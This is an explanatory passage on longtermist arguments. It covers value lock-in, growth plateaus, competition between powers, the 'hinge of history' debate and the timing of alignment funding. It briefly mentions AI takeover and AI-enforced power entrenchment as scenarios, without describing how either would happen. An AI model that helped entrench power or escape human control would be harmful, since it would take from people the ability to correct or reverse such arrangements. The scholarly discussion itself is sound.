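A plateau would help such arrangements last, because new technology is one of the main things that upset existing powers. Forethought argues that once people have invented everything they can, this source of change will disappear.

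Growth also lets weaker powers catch up. If one country has 60% of the world's resources and another has 40%, the weaker country can catch up in about 40 years by growing one percentage point faster. Once neither can grow any more, the weaker country can catch up only through trade, gifts or force.

However, growth can level off while people still have plenty left to discover. If a shortage of workers or energy stops growth, a new invention might restart it. Only a plateau near the limits of technology would rule out such a restart. Lock-in also doesn't require a plateau, since an AI-enforced constitution could take effect while the economy was still growing quickly.

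Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, admits that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of the argument. Rulers have probably always wanted to keep things as they were, but they died, younger generations replaced their supporters, and nobody could watch an entire population. Digital people wouldn't have to age, and whoever ran their computers could monitor everything they did.

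Karnofsky adds that a society that prefers to stay open can still choose lock-in later, but may be unable to reverse that choice. If each open society has a 1% chance per century of choosing lock-in, about 63% of them will have done so after 10,000 years. Digital people who ran a hundred times as fast as humans would live through those 10,000 years in a century.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a related process called "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. For example, leaders who secured their position for ten years might use that time to develop technology that secured it for a hundred.

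Competition is the best reason to doubt this, because even a government with total control at home could lose a war. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a book review published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says MacAskill confuses two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or competition could continue until the values that are best at spreading became the most common.

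If competition determines which values survive, the choices people make this century might matter much less, because many different starting points could lead to the same result. Preserving a particular set of values would then require both giving AI the right goals and limiting competition. Karnofsky thinks what happens this century might still determine whether the future is shaped by competition, lock-in or something less predictable.

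The distances between stars could protect early arrangements from competition. Researchers at Forethought think star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach the ten nearest systems in about a decade, and they would be hard to catch or recall. This part of the case depends on guesses about warfare that nobody can test yet.

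MacAskill estimates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as expected variance, leaving the rest to later centuries. He attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Karnofsky thinks that even if lock-in is impossible, this century could be humanity's last chance to influence the change to a world that humans no longer run.

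### Whether this century is special

Karnofsky argues that this century deserves unusual attention because civilisation could eventually become stable and spread across the galaxy, AI that automated research could get us there much faster than people expect, and such AI will probably arrive this century. In 2021 he estimated a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These forecasts matter more for how urgent alignment work is than today's unusually fast growth does, since growth has been unusually fast for two hundred years.

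The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay predicts that growth will fade, but it gives a reason why fast growth itself might matter. It compares civilisation to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. Patterns that form while the balloon is inflating grow with it and leave a lasting mark, unlike earlier and later ones. But the essay also raises the possibility that individuals had more influence when the population was much smaller.

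In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) doubted that our time is the most influential. He measured influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly instead of investing it. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. We would need extraordinarily strong evidence to believe we are among them, and MacAskill thought it more likely that people who believed this had made a mistake.

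He considered fast growth the strongest argument on the other side, because people who invent things quickly are more likely to come across a technology that decides the future. But this argument applies to every century of fast growth, not just ours. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within a 10,000-year period of fast growth. If each of the period's 100 centuries is equally likely, the chance for ours is 0.1%. It would be much higher if growth exploded this century and used up most of the discoveries, but we would need separate evidence that an explosion is coming.

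Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will survive. People who call this century special often do so because they think we might not. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone gives:

0.1 × (1 million / 7.7 billion) ≈ 1 in 77,000

This is about 13 trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. It's still a low starting point, but ordinary evidence about AI could raise it to a level worth acting on.

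MacAskill also argued that influence has tended to increase over time because people have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival, and we might look just as ignorant to people in 2400. This is a good reason to expect future researchers to understand alignment better than we do, but people in 2400 can't prevent an AI catastrophe in 2040.

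He concluded that, in practice, altruists should generally invest their money and let later generations spend it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear, because anything people do now for the distant future could count as an investment. Alignment research, for example, uses up money today but produces knowledge that later researchers can build on.

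MacAskill has since become more worried about the near future. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky recommends doing whatever is clearly helpful now and otherwise getting into a position to act later. He adds in *Cold Takes on AI* that people can't necessarily leave the stranger risks from AI until they've dealt with the more familiar ones.

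For someone funding alignment research, when dangerous AI arrives matters more than how important this century is compared with others. At a 5% return, a fund grows about 2.7-fold in 20 years, so waiting is better if each dollar spent then would achieve more than 38% of what it would achieve now. If there's a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives first and makes the saved money useless, that threshold rises to 75% in the cases where there's still time to spend it. Waiting is even harder to justify for research that takes years to produce results, because it has to start earlier.
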